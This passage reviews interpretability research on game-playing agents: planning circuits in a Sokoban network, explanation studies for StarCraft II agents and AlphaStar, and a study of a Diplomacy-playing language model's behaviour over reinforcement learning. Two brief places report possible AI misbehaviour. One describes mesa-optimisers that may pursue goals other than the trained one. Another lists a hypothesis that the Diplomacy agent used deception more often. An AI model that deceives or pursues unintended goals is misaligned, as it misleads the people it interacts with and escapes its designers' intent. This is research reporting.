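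The faster improvement is weak evidence, since a poor plan has more room to improve. In a more convincing experiment, whenever the agent was about to walk in a loop, the researchers instead held it still for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then moved for at least 30 steps exactly as it would have after the loop, so the time mattered more than the walking.

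Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the agent with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent stood still, while the total time it spent on loops and standing still hardly changed. A few loops may still be accidents.

The delay helps because the network otherwise tends to act too soon. Six thinking steps raised the share of medium levels that the agent solved by 4.7 percentage points. In the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

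### Channels that store future pushes

Probes can show that a plan exists and improves, but not how the weights produce it. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025; later version titled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues set out to explain this for the network from the 2024 study. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled most of them.

| Group | Channels | What the activations represent |
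|---|---|---|
| Box path | 20 | The direction of a future push from each square |
| Player path | 10 | The direction of the player's future move from each square |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next move | 8 | The player's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly the targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels. If a box-right channel is highly active on a square, the agent will push a box to the right from there. (Some channels use negative activations for this, but they otherwise work the same way.)

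Two boxes may have to pass through the same square in different directions. The network handles this with short-term channels for roughly the next 10 moves and long-term channels for about 10 to 50 moves ahead. Suppose the first box will go right from a square and the second will later go down from it. The short-term box-right channel holds the first push and keeps the short-term box-down channel inactive, while a long-term channel stores the second push. Once the first box has gone, the short-term box-down channel is no longer held inactive, and the second push moves into it from the long-term channel.

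### How a path grows

Planning begins with weights that detect the boxes, targets and player and activate the path channels on nearby squares, forward from a box and backward from a target. Other kernels then extend these initial path segments. A box that moves right from one square may well continue right from the next, so the forward kernel for box-right passes activation to the square on the right. The backward kernel passes activation to the square on the left, from which the box would have to come.

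In simplified form, the new activation of the box-right channel in column c of a row is

f × R(c − 1) + b × R(c + 1) + turns − stops

Here R is the channel's current activation, and f and b are the weights for forward and backward extension. "Turns" is input from the channels for other directions, which lets a path turn, for example from down to right. The weights on this input are smaller than f and b, so the network mostly extends a path in a straight line and turns when the line can go no further. "Stops" is negative input at walls, targets and other boundaries.

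Taufeeque and colleagues compare these kernels to the transition model of a search program, the part that lists which states can follow from the current one. But the kernels treat each box separately and encode which push can come before or after another, rather than simulating whole positions.

### Two routes to the same target

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. The grid below shows the same layout, but its size is invented. B is the box, T is the target, and there is enough open floor around the grid for the player to get behind the box.

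```
B . . .
. . . .
. . . .
. . . T
```

In (row, column) coordinates, the box is at (1,1) and the target is at (4,4). At the start, the box-down and box-right channels are about equally active at (1,1). The network activates box-right at (4,3), the square to the left of the target, and box-down at (3,4), the square above it.

The kernels then extend all four pieces. The box-down path grows from (1,1) towards the bottom row, where it meets the box-right path growing back from the target. The other two pieces meet in the top right corner. Negative input at the target stops the kernels from extending the paths onto it. The network now represents two complete routes.

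| Route | Box-down active at | Box-right active at |
|---|---|---|
| Down, then right | (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) | (4,1), (4,2), (4,3) |
| Right, then down | (1,4), (2,4), (3,4) | (1,1), (1,2), (1,3) |

The routes conflict only at (1,1), where both channels are active. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, and each channel also reinforces itself. As an invented example, suppose that each update follows this rule:

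new down = 1.5 × down − 0.5 × right

new right = 1.5 × right − 0.5 × down

If down starts at 1.0 and right at 0.9, the gap between them doubles with every update. After four updates, down is at 1.75 and right is at 0.15. In the real level, down wins because its weights for reinforcing itself are slightly larger. The network settles on down at the box's square by the end of its computation for the second move, and the other route then fades. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

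To push the box down, the player has to stand above it. The network therefore passes the box's path, shifted up one square, into the player path channels, which extend a route from the player to that position. Four of the next-move channels pick out the move at the player's current square. Four others copy it across the whole grid, where the last part of the network reads it. After each move, input from the new position cancels the arrow that the agent has just followed.

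### Backing out of a dead end

The kernels that extend a path also help to remove it. In a 20-by-20 level, a path growing back from the target reached a junction and continued straight up instead of turning, because the weights for straight lines are larger. It then turned at a wall and ran into another wall.

That second wall made the activation at the end of the path strongly negative. The extension kernels passed the negative activation along the path towards the junction, as they had passed positive activation before. As the failed path weakened, the other branch grew and connected with the path from the box.

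Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by making the negative activations near the wall positive. The network then kept the failed path and tried to complete it through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, using cases in which the activation for a planned push had fallen by more than half in one step, just after the activation at a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the neighbouring activation positive prevented the fall in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. The difference may be partly because short-term channels also use negative activations in the competition between directions. The researchers chose cases that already looked like pruning, so the figures do not measure how often the network abandons a path for some other reason.

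### Testing the path channels

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should damage play more than erasing the memory of other channels. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the stored activations of a group of channels with those the network would compute from the previous position alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still respond to recent input but lost everything from earlier moves.

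| Channels without their earlier memory | Fall in the solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row is the important control because it shows that the number of channels alone does not explain the larger effect. But a fall of 10.5 per cent means the other channels store something useful.

In a second experiment, the researchers took 10,000 moves from ordinary play and edited channels according to their labels to make the agent choose a different move. Editing the box path channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases and editing the player path channels in 53.2 per cent. The player path figure is low partly because in some cases the player was pushing a box, and those channels have less influence then. Editing both groups together worked in 88.1 per cent of cases.

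The next-move channels scored about 99 per cent, but they feed almost directly into the output, so their score is weak evidence of planning. The box path result is stronger evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues do not list scores for equally large edits to unrelated channels, although Bush and colleagues used random probes as a similar control for their own agent.

The explanation also led to the surprising prediction that the network should prefer the route that connects first, even if it is longer. Usually the shortest route connects first, because paths grow one square at a time, so Taufeeque and colleagues tested the prediction by giving the network a head start on two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, leaving a gap of two squares in each. The network chose the longer route, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When they widened the longer route's gap to three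 squares, the network chose the shorter route.

The researchers also tested the network on larger levels. Its final part only fits a 10-by-10 grid, so they replaced it with a small probe that predicts the next move. The network solved the level with the dead end at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40, because activations faded as the paths grew longer. It solved the 40-by-40 version when the researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain its memory by 1.2. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the detailed results show that the network succeeded at 1.2 and that its plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4.

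This success supports the idea that fading paths caused the failure. But strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, which suggests that other parts of the network also matter.

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four more DRC networks trained from different random starting weights. All had short-term and long-term path channels and similar kernels for extending paths, and most had the same pattern of competition. The researchers found these channels with an automatic method that had only partly reproduced their own labels on the first network. They did not repeat the interventions on the four additional networks.

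### Does the network search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing several plans, partly because they could not find an estimate of each plan's value with a probe. The later study found two plans active at the same time and a mechanism that selects one. It also suggested that the probe had failed because a plan's strength is spread along its path rather than stored as a single number.

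Whether this strength counts as a value is partly a matter of definition. Taufeeque and colleagues compare it to the value function of a search program, but in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call it only "sort of a value function". The network's choice of the 13-square route supports the more cautious wording. Training penalised every step, yet the network favoured the route with the stronger activation when the two connected, without comparing their lengths.

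The slides also describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Such a system could pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. In this network the difference is harmless because the shortest route normally connects first.

### What the description leaves out

The explanation does well on intervention tests and covers the whole process from detecting a box to choosing a move. It explains how the agent finds a route for one box much better than how it coordinates four. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say when the agent will switch from one box to another. Small changes, such as moving the player by one square, sometimes change which plan the network chooses, and they could not identify why. These gaps are serious because much of the difficulty of Sokoban lies in the order of pushes.

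The 21 unlabelled channels may account for some of this. The researchers say these channels are not very useful overall, but sometimes matter and seem to matter more on difficult levels. Each layer also has a second kind of memory, which the researchers mostly leave out of their analysis. Replacing it with its average at the start of each move cut the solve rate by about 21 per cent.

The kernels are also less regular than the description suggests. Their average over many pairs of channels clearly shows forward and backward extension. But when Taufeeque and colleagues displayed the individual kernels that connect box-down channels, most did not have the ideal pattern. The irregularities may be noise that cancels out, or they may do something that the explanation misses.

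A reconstruction test could help decide between these possibilities, but the paper reports no program written from the description. One could start by replacing the learned kernels with clean, hand-written ones and measuring how many levels the agent still solves. Without thinking steps, the original agent solves 76.6 per cent of medium levels and 42.8 per cent of hard ones. If the hand-written version did equally well and failed on the same levels, the irregularities would hardly matter. If it solved only levels where the boxes don't interfere with one another, the hand-written kernels would be missing the coordination between boxes.

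The explanation's predictions are also largely untested. The path channels predict the agent's moves well, but reading them requires running the network. Someone with only the written description could predict that the agent will usually choose the route that connects first, but often couldn't tell which box it will push next.

### A small network on a grid

The DRC network has about 1.28 million adjustable numbers, while GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, has 124 million. The DRC network's small size makes it easier to study, and so does its structure. Each activation belongs to a square, so researchers can lay a channel over the level and see what it represents. The network also uses the same kernels on every square, so an explanation of what a kernel does on one square applies to all of them. A transformer that plays chess keeps some of these advantages,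 but a language model has no board on which researchers could draw its plans.

Other networks may plan differently. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without a memory and in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man. But Taufeeque and colleagues traced path extension through the weights only in DRC networks, and they acknowledge that a transformer might learn another algorithm.

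The Sokoban agent shows that reinforcement learning can produce something close to search without anyone building it in, but it is a poor guide to how hard such a mechanism would be to find in a large model. The slides suggest using the agent as a test case for automated interpretability. It would be a harder test than most of those given to the automated investigator HYVE. Researchers could check whether an automated system finds the path channels and perhaps identifies some of the 21 channels that people could not label.

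## StarCraft II: whether explanations help people predict an agent

A Sokoban level has one player and a few boxes, all visible, and researchers can draw the network's plan on the same small grid. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players act continuously and at the same time. Each gathers resources, builds bases and an army, and tries to destroy the other's. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and must scout to learn what the opponent is doing. Professionals regularly take several hundred actions a minute.

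Play in StarCraft II is hard to explain. An extra base may help only minutes later, in a battle on the other side of the map. A move that looks foolish to a spectator who sees everything may have been sensible given what the player could see. Too much also happens for anyone to inspect it all. Several research groups have therefore tested explanations of such games by asking people to predict what an agent will do or to rate the explanations.

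### What commentators explain and what players ask

In *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2021) studied professional commentators as a possible model for automatic explanations. They collected 1,024 explanations from 16 commentators across ten tournament games and sorted them by the questions the explanations answered. To find out what people want to know, they also gave ten pairs of experienced players a 16-minute replay and told them that one competitor was an AI with some flaws. Both were human, because the researchers could not find an AI that played well enough. The pairs could pause and rewind the replay, and they wrote down the decisions they thought were critical to the result.

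| Kind of question | Commentators' answers | Players' questions |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | 44% | 73% |
| What could happen? | 28% | 8% |
| How should one play? | 17% | 4% |
| Was that a good move? | 8% | 4% |
| Why did the player do that? | 2% | 7% |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | under 1% | 3% |

"Why" questions were rare in both groups, although earlier research on other AI systems had found that people asked them most. This is partly because answering them takes effort. The answer has to connect two moments, as when a commentator explained that a player would invest in air defences after seeing the opponent's first flying units. Commentators seldom had time for this during a live game. More often they described what was happening and what might come next, and left the audience to make the connection.

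Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, which makes the players' figures less reliable. The players also had only each other to ask, and may not have asked about things a partner could not know. People might ask "why" more often if they were using a system that could answer. About half of the players' "why" and "why didn't" questions came after a surprise, such as a large army left standing in a corner.

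The players also missed decisions that they considered important. Eight of the ten pairs listed new bases among the critical decisions, but only one pair noted all eight bases built during the game. Penney and colleagues found nine cases where something distracted a pair from a new base, and in eight of them the distraction was fighting or the prospect of fighting. Some pairs missed a base built 90 seconds into the game, when there were only 13 objects in it. The players stopped noting scouting once fighting began, about five minutes in, but two professional commentators on the same game made most of their remarks about scouting after that point. People can't ask about a decision they haven't noticed, so a system that only answers questions would fail to explain some of the decisions they consider important.

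### Answering "why not" from a causal model

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) built a system that answers "why" and "why not" questions about a trained StarCraft II agent. The agent played a simplified version of the game, with four actions and nine variables describing its situation.

The system uses a graph in which each variable is a node and each arrow carries the name of an action. The researchers draw the arrows by hand. For every variable X, and every action A that affects it, there is an equation

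X = F(variables with an arrow labelled A into X)

In one equation, the number of supply depots after the action "build a supply depot" depends on the number of workers. A program fits the equations by regression to records of the agent's training. Depots and barracks affect the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. The agent is rewarded for destroying them.

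To answer "why did it do that?", the system follows the arrows from the action to the reward and reports the first and last links. To answer "why not?", it also traces the chain for the action the agent did not take and reports where the two chains differ.

In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, one supply depot and two barracks, and it builds another depot. A user asks why it did not build barracks. The system calculates the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, which differ from the real situation only in having three depots instead of one. It therefore answers that building a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

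This answer describes what depots are good for in the game. The graph contains nothing from inside the agent's network, so the agent may have chosen the depot for another reason, such as a habit of building one at that stage. Madumal and colleagues checked the equations against the agent's behaviour, and the best version predicted its next action 94.7 per cent of the time. Because there are only four actions, this figure should be compared with the score from always guessing the most common one, which the paper does not give. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a decision tree that represents the agent's policy, so explanations can also use the conditions in which the agent acts.

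Madumal and colleagues then tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. The first group only watched the agent play. The second also received simple explanations of the form "this action is likely to increase that variable". The third received brief causal explanations, and the fourth received detailed ones. After five training clips, each person watched eight new ones and chose what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong answer earned none, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

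| Group | Average score out of 16 | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.53 | 53% |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 56% |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 63% |
| Causal, brief | 10.90 | 68% |

The brief causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation (p = 0.006) or the simpler explanations (p = 0.034). The detailed version was not significantly better than either. The brief version's gain over no explanation was modest, a little more than one extra correct prediction in eight. But half of the test clips showed new behaviour that people could work out only by combining explanations from different training clips. People did only slightly worse on those clips, so they had learned more than a list of examples.

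People who received the brief causal explanations predicted the agent better than the group with simpler explanations, but they did not report understanding it significantly better or trusting it significantly more. They did rate their explanations as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficient in detail. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer contact, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

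### Showing the rewards that an agent expects

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds of display on 124 people who were not AI experts, using an agent that played a simple real-time strategy game.

One display used bars to show the agent's forecast for each type of reward separately. The forecast for an action a in a state s is then a sum,

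Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

with one term for each type. Suppose that an agent expects an attack on a fort to earn 60 points for damage to the enemy and to cost 20 for damage to itself, while an attack on a tank would earn 45 and cost nothing. The totals are 40 and 45, and the bars show that the agent prefers the tank because the fort would hit back. If the agent really does choose the action with the highest total, the bars are part of the calculation that produced the choice, although they do not explain how the network arrived at each forecast.

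The other display was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that mattered most to the agent's choice. Only people who saw both displays described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. A longer report on the research, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), found that using both took disproportionate mental effort. In some situations, people with both displays predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. An explanation can therefore help people describe an agent in general and still mislead them about a particular move.

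### What a saliency map leaves open

A common way to make a saliency map is to blur one small region of the screen at a time and measure how much the network's output changes. The regions with the largest changes appear brightest. These may not be the regions the agent is paying attention to, so an explanation that assumes they are could be wrong.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental support. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

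Blurring is also an intervention, but it produces screens the game could never show, and the network may respond to them oddly. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's state and let the game draw a normal screen. They tested three explanations suggested by saliency maps of agents playing two Atari games.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often highlight the area around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel elsewhere should be just as bright on the map. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer on the left and brighter on the right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. This is evidence against the agent having learned to aim at tunnels in general, though it may still aim at those in familiar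 places. Recording where it sent the ball after each shift would have been a more direct test.

The other game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. On the map, the displayed score was often as bright as the agent's own character, so perhaps the agent used the score to find its way round the board. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent then earned fewer points, usually because it died earlier, and the size of the drop depended on the change. Yet the score's brightness on the map changed over time in almost the same way in every version. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not which changes would do the most harm.

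Enemies near the player also seemed brighter in the saliency maps than distant ones, as they would be if the agent watched for danger. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies nearer or further away made almost no difference. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

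Board games allow a cleaner check because a researcher can remove a piece and still have a position that the network can evaluate normally. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, used this to evaluate saliency methods in Breakthrough, where players win by advancing a piece to the far side of the board. One test removes the pieces that a saliency map rates as least important, one after another. Another compares the chances of winning after removing the highest-rated piece or the lowest-rated piece. If the map is right, removing the highest-rated piece should change the chances of winning far more. Pálsson also examined how much importance the maps give to a piece that is about to win the game.

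The thesis also reports only a moderate correlation between how well a probe could read a concept from a game network and how important that concept was to the network's evaluation, so a probe's success is limited evidence that the network relies on the concept.

### Feeling informed and predicting correctly

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation was clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that such ratings show what people prefer, and that researchers also need to measure what people can do with an explanation. For example, they could test whether people can predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or work out what would make it act differently. When people and agents work as a team, researchers can measure the team's performance and how often its members get in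 each other's way.

People may easily guess an agent's next action, and knowing it may reveal little about a plan that takes hundreds of steps. Researchers can easily check guesses about the agent's overall goal because they chose the reward, but they have to train a separate agent for every goal. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, applied the goal measure to the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They trained each agent to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people each answered 16 questions about which goal an agent had, four for each kind of explanation. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

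| Explanation | Correct goal | How well people thought it helped them understand, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards that the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the description of the next action almost as helpful as the video, but they were right little more than half as often with the description as with the video. When they were very confident in an answer based on the description, they were right only 20.8 per cent of the time. They rated the forecast of rewards least helpful, but their accuracy with it was the second highest. With saliency maps, they did no better than guessing, and the answer they chose most often was wrong for each of the four goals.

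The better results also need to be interpreted carefully. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from a minus sign. The forecast of rewards was close to useless for the other three goals. The video may have worked because it let people watch the agent play. A comparison with a group that watched ordinary, unselected recordings would have shown whether the explanation added anything.

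Ratings still matter, since people are unlikely to use an explanation they find confusing. But they can't replace measuring accuracy. High confidence combined with low accuracy is dangerous because someone who feels informed has less reason to check, and may end up worse off than someone with no explanation. The same doubt applies when a language model gives the ratings, as in the tests of AXIS.

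StarCraft research has not always separated whether people like an explanation from whether it helps them predict the agent. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that summarises how trained agents control four tanks in a battle. In one case, the program reduced a game of 254 time steps to 26 entries, such as a direction of movement or an enemy to attack. People watched videos with and without the explanations and rated them for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. Overall agreement that the explanations were good was 86.67 per cent in a simple scenario and 83.33 per cent in a harder one. The researchers collected only ratings. They could have tested prediction by stopping each video halfway and asking which enemy the tanks would attack next.

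Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, describe StarCraft II combat strategies in a form that a program can check. They sort recorded battles into groups with similar behaviour and search for logical formulas that fit each group. A formula might state that the agent does one thing until another happens. Agents are rarely perfectly consistent, so a formula can require only that

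(steps at which the statement is true) / (all steps) ≥ r

An agent that attacks in 95 per cent of steps would fail a rule that it always attacks, but would pass if the rule required attacks in at least 90 per cent of steps (r = 0.9). Anyone can test such a formula's predictions without relying on opinion, by running it on new battles and counting how often it holds. Passing would show that the agent behaves this way, but not why it does.

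### AlphaStar, judged from its games

DeepMind's AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft agent of its time. It beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. MaNa then won an exhibition game in which DeepMind made AlphaStar control the game in a more human way. Penney and colleagues studied how two commentators explained these games live, and how MaNa and one of the commentators, Artosis, analysed them afterwards, when they could pause and rewind.

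Even these experts struggled to predict AlphaStar. Players usually block the entrance to their base with a wall of buildings, but AlphaStar did so only occasionally, and MaNa could find no pattern. One reason may be that AlphaStar was a team of five differently configured networks, so a correct explanation of one network's play might not have applied to the network in the next game.

The experts' judgments also changed as AlphaStar kept winning. Players conventionally put 16 workers on the minerals at each base, because further workers add little income. AlphaStar often had more than 20 and once had 27. The commentators first treated this as a mistake, then began to wonder whether professionals had been building too few. In the exhibition game, MaNa had 21. In his later analysis, Artosis checked the income figures and found that AlphaStar had the higher income in every game.

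Artosis proposed two reasons for the extra workers. They might be insurance against raids, since losing five workers out of 24 does little damage, or AlphaStar might be preparing to move them to its next base once it was ready. Either would be a good reason for a person to build them. If the workers are insurance, AlphaStar should build fewer when the opponent can't raid its base, and if they are meant for the next base, it should build fewer when it has nowhere to expand. Nobody tested these predictions in the games that Penney and colleagues studied, and Artosis himself warned against rationalising everything AlphaStar did.

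Two experts, Artosis and MaNa, watched the same replay and disagreed about one strange move. AlphaStar had put up a small support building inside MaNa's base, and both experts laughed at it. After about eight minutes of analysis, Artosis decided that the building had been a worthwhile sacrifice because it distracted MaNa's units. MaNa had suspected a master plan during the game, but later thought the move made no sense and blamed the loss on human error.

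Penney and colleagues' study shows how AlphaStar behaved and how experts interpreted its behavior. DeepMind trained the network on game data, partly by supervised learning and partly by reinforcement learning, but researchers can't tell from that or from the replays what the network computes when it orders another worker. It might be forecasting a raid or planning a new base, or it might have learned only that agents with more workers tend to win. To find out, researchers would need access to the network itself, so that they could probe its activations for a coming raid or a planned base, then edit those activations to see whether it stops building workers.

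## Diplomacy: hypotheses drawn from thousands of training games

AlphaStar's replays contain actions but no words, so commentators could only guess at its reasons. A language model that plays the board game Diplomacy leaves much more to read, because it negotiates in writing and keeps a private diary. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines how such an agent's behaviour changed during training. The researchers collected 6,400 trajectories from two training runs. Each trajectory is a transcript of the agent's messages, diary entries and commands, and is typically about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. This was too much text for people to read, so the researchers used language models to propose hypotheses and then tested whether these were useful.

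### Playing France

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the early twentieth century. They fight over supply centres, and a player who holds more than half of them wins. The players negotiate before each round of moves, then all submit their orders in secret. An attack usually needs the support of a second unit, so players need allies, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

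Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, describe software that lets ordinary language models play by giving them the board as text. They score each game as

years survived + supply centres held + years remaining after a win

France scores 35 if it survives all 25 years with 10 supply centres, and 25 + 18 + 5 = 48 if it wins in the twentieth year with 18.

Yan and colleagues' agent was a Qwen3 language model trained with reinforcement learning to play France. Its reward included a bonus of 0.02 for every message it sent during movement phases. One of the two training runs kept improving, while the other levelled off.

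### Summaries and features

Yan and colleagues mostly worked with 1,800 of the trajectories, taken from 25 batches of each run. One method produced hypotheses by summarising in layers. A language model shortened each trajectory to about 10,000 tokens, then condensed the 36 summaries from each batch into one. Finally, a language model read the batch summaries and proposed ways the agent's behaviour had changed.

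The other method applied a sparse autoencoder to the activations of a different language model, Gemma 3, rather than to the agent's. The researchers had Gemma read the transcripts and recorded which of about 262,000 features were active at each token. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, call a model used this way a "reader model" and note that it can label text from any source. The features therefore describe the agent's writing, and would be identical for two agents that wrote the same words for entirely different reasons.

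Yan and colleagues kept only the features active on the agent's own words. They added up each feature's activations over a trajectory and calculated how closely the total followed the batch number. A language model labelled the features that changed most and rated how interesting they were. In a step the researchers call Meta-Autointerp, a language model then grouped related features that had changed in the same direction and wrote one hypothesis for each group. One group combined four features that responded to Napoleonic role-play, including royal titles and talk of empire, both of which became much more common around batch 13.

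About 60 per cent of all features increased with training, so an increase is not remarkable in itself. Longer transcripts may be part of the reason, because the agent earned a bonus for sending messages and most features have larger totals in longer transcripts. For the Napoleon group, Yan and colleagues also counted keywords and adjusted for length, and these counts rose similarly.

The summaries described broad changes, such as alliances against Germany and fewer errors with the game's commands. The features captured details of wording, such as ultimatums, formal treaty language and switches into foreign languages. Jiang and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared features with language models' descriptions of text.

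### What the developers preferred

Three developers who built the training system rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They answered two yes-or-no questions about each: whether it helped them understand the change in behaviour and was worth exploring, and whether its meaning was clear enough to apply to new examples. The table shows the share of yes answers and the results of a separate test in which language models judged whether a passage came from early or late in training.

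| Source of hypotheses | Helpful | Clear | Significantly improved the judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 |

The developers rated summaries and grouped features almost equally. With three raters and 14 summary hypotheses, 0.90 is about 38 yes answers out of 42, compared with 51 out of 60 for grouped features. Their ratings therefore did not indicate that most of the summary hypotheses would fail the judging test. But the developers had said only that the hypotheses were worth exploring, and an idea can be worth exploring and still turn out to be wrong.

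### Early or late?

For the judging test, Yan and colleagues used 50 pairs of 250-token excerpts, with one excerpt in each pair from the first five batches and one from the last five. They asked language models from three families which excerpt came later, once without a hypothesis, as a baseline, and once with one.

Suppose the agent politely offers to keep its armies out of Burgundy in excerpt A, and threatens Germany in the name of the French Empire in excerpt B. A judge with no hypothesis has little reason to choose one over the other, but a judge who has read the hypothesis that the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona, with royal titles and grand rhetoric, will probably choose B.

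The researchers used McNemar's test to decide whether a hypothesis helped. The test counts only the pairs where the judge was right in one condition and wrong in the other. In an invented example with 50 pairs, the hypothesis corrects 16 answers and makes 4 right answers wrong. Accuracy rises by (16 − 4) / 50, or 24 percentage points. If the hypothesis made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1 per cent of the time, so the improvement is statistically significant.

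The choice of excerpts makes this test easier to pass than it seems. For a behaviour that supposedly increases, the late excerpt came from passages selected because they showed it, while the early excerpt was random. Let p be the share of early excerpts that show the behaviour. A judge who follows the hypothesis is right unless both excerpts show it, and then has to guess, so the expected accuracy is

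1 − p/2

If p is 5 per cent, accuracy is 97.5 per cent. The share of late passages that show the behaviour does not appear in the formula, so a hypothesis could pass even if the behaviour had not become more common at all. If both excerpts are random, and q is the share of late ones that show the behaviour, expected accuracy is instead

1/2 + (q − p)/2

This is 50 per cent when nothing has changed and only 60 per cent when the behaviour has risen from 5 to 25 per cent of excerpts.

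When Yan and colleagues also ran the test with random excerpts, the average gain from feature hypotheses fell only from 8.0 to 7.0 percentage points, so selecting the excerpts does not explain the whole effect. But the 26 successes out of 29 come from the selected excerpts. In the same comparison, summary hypotheses gained an average of 8.3 points with either kind of excerpt, slightly more than feature hypotheses did. The large gap in the number of significant hypotheses may therefore exaggerate how much more useful the features were.

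At the baseline, the three judges' agreement score was only 0.04, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a hypothesis, it rose to 0.61. Yan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the hypotheses supply a real signal, but any clear hint would make judges agree more, whether or not it was true. Better evidence is that when all three judges agreed, they were right 97 per cent of the time, although this figure also depends on how the excerpts were selected.

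A stronger control would be to run the whole procedure on batches in shuffled order, which removes any real trend, and count how many hypotheses still pass. Another would be to run it with a deliberately poor autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Labels that make sense are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything meaningful. Yan and colleagues did not report how many groups of features from a partly random autoencoder would pass their test.

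### When people used the hypotheses

In a second user study, 32 volunteers compared early and late excerpts themselves. Each person answered five questions without a hypothesis and then the same five with one. Without a hypothesis, people were right 48 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The table shows some of the results for the 18 hypotheses tested.

| Hypothesis about the agent | Source | People's accuracy with it |
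|---|---|---|
| Claims territory as "mine" and "yours" more often | Grouped features | 100% |
| Focuses more on attacking Germany | Summaries | 89% |
| Adopts an imperial persona more often | Grouped features | 83% |
| Proposes formal non-aggression pacts more often | Grouped features | 33% |
| Uses deception more often | Summaries | 25% |
| Negotiates in foreign languages more often | Grouped features | 20% |
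| Struggles less with the game's commands | Summaries | 0% |

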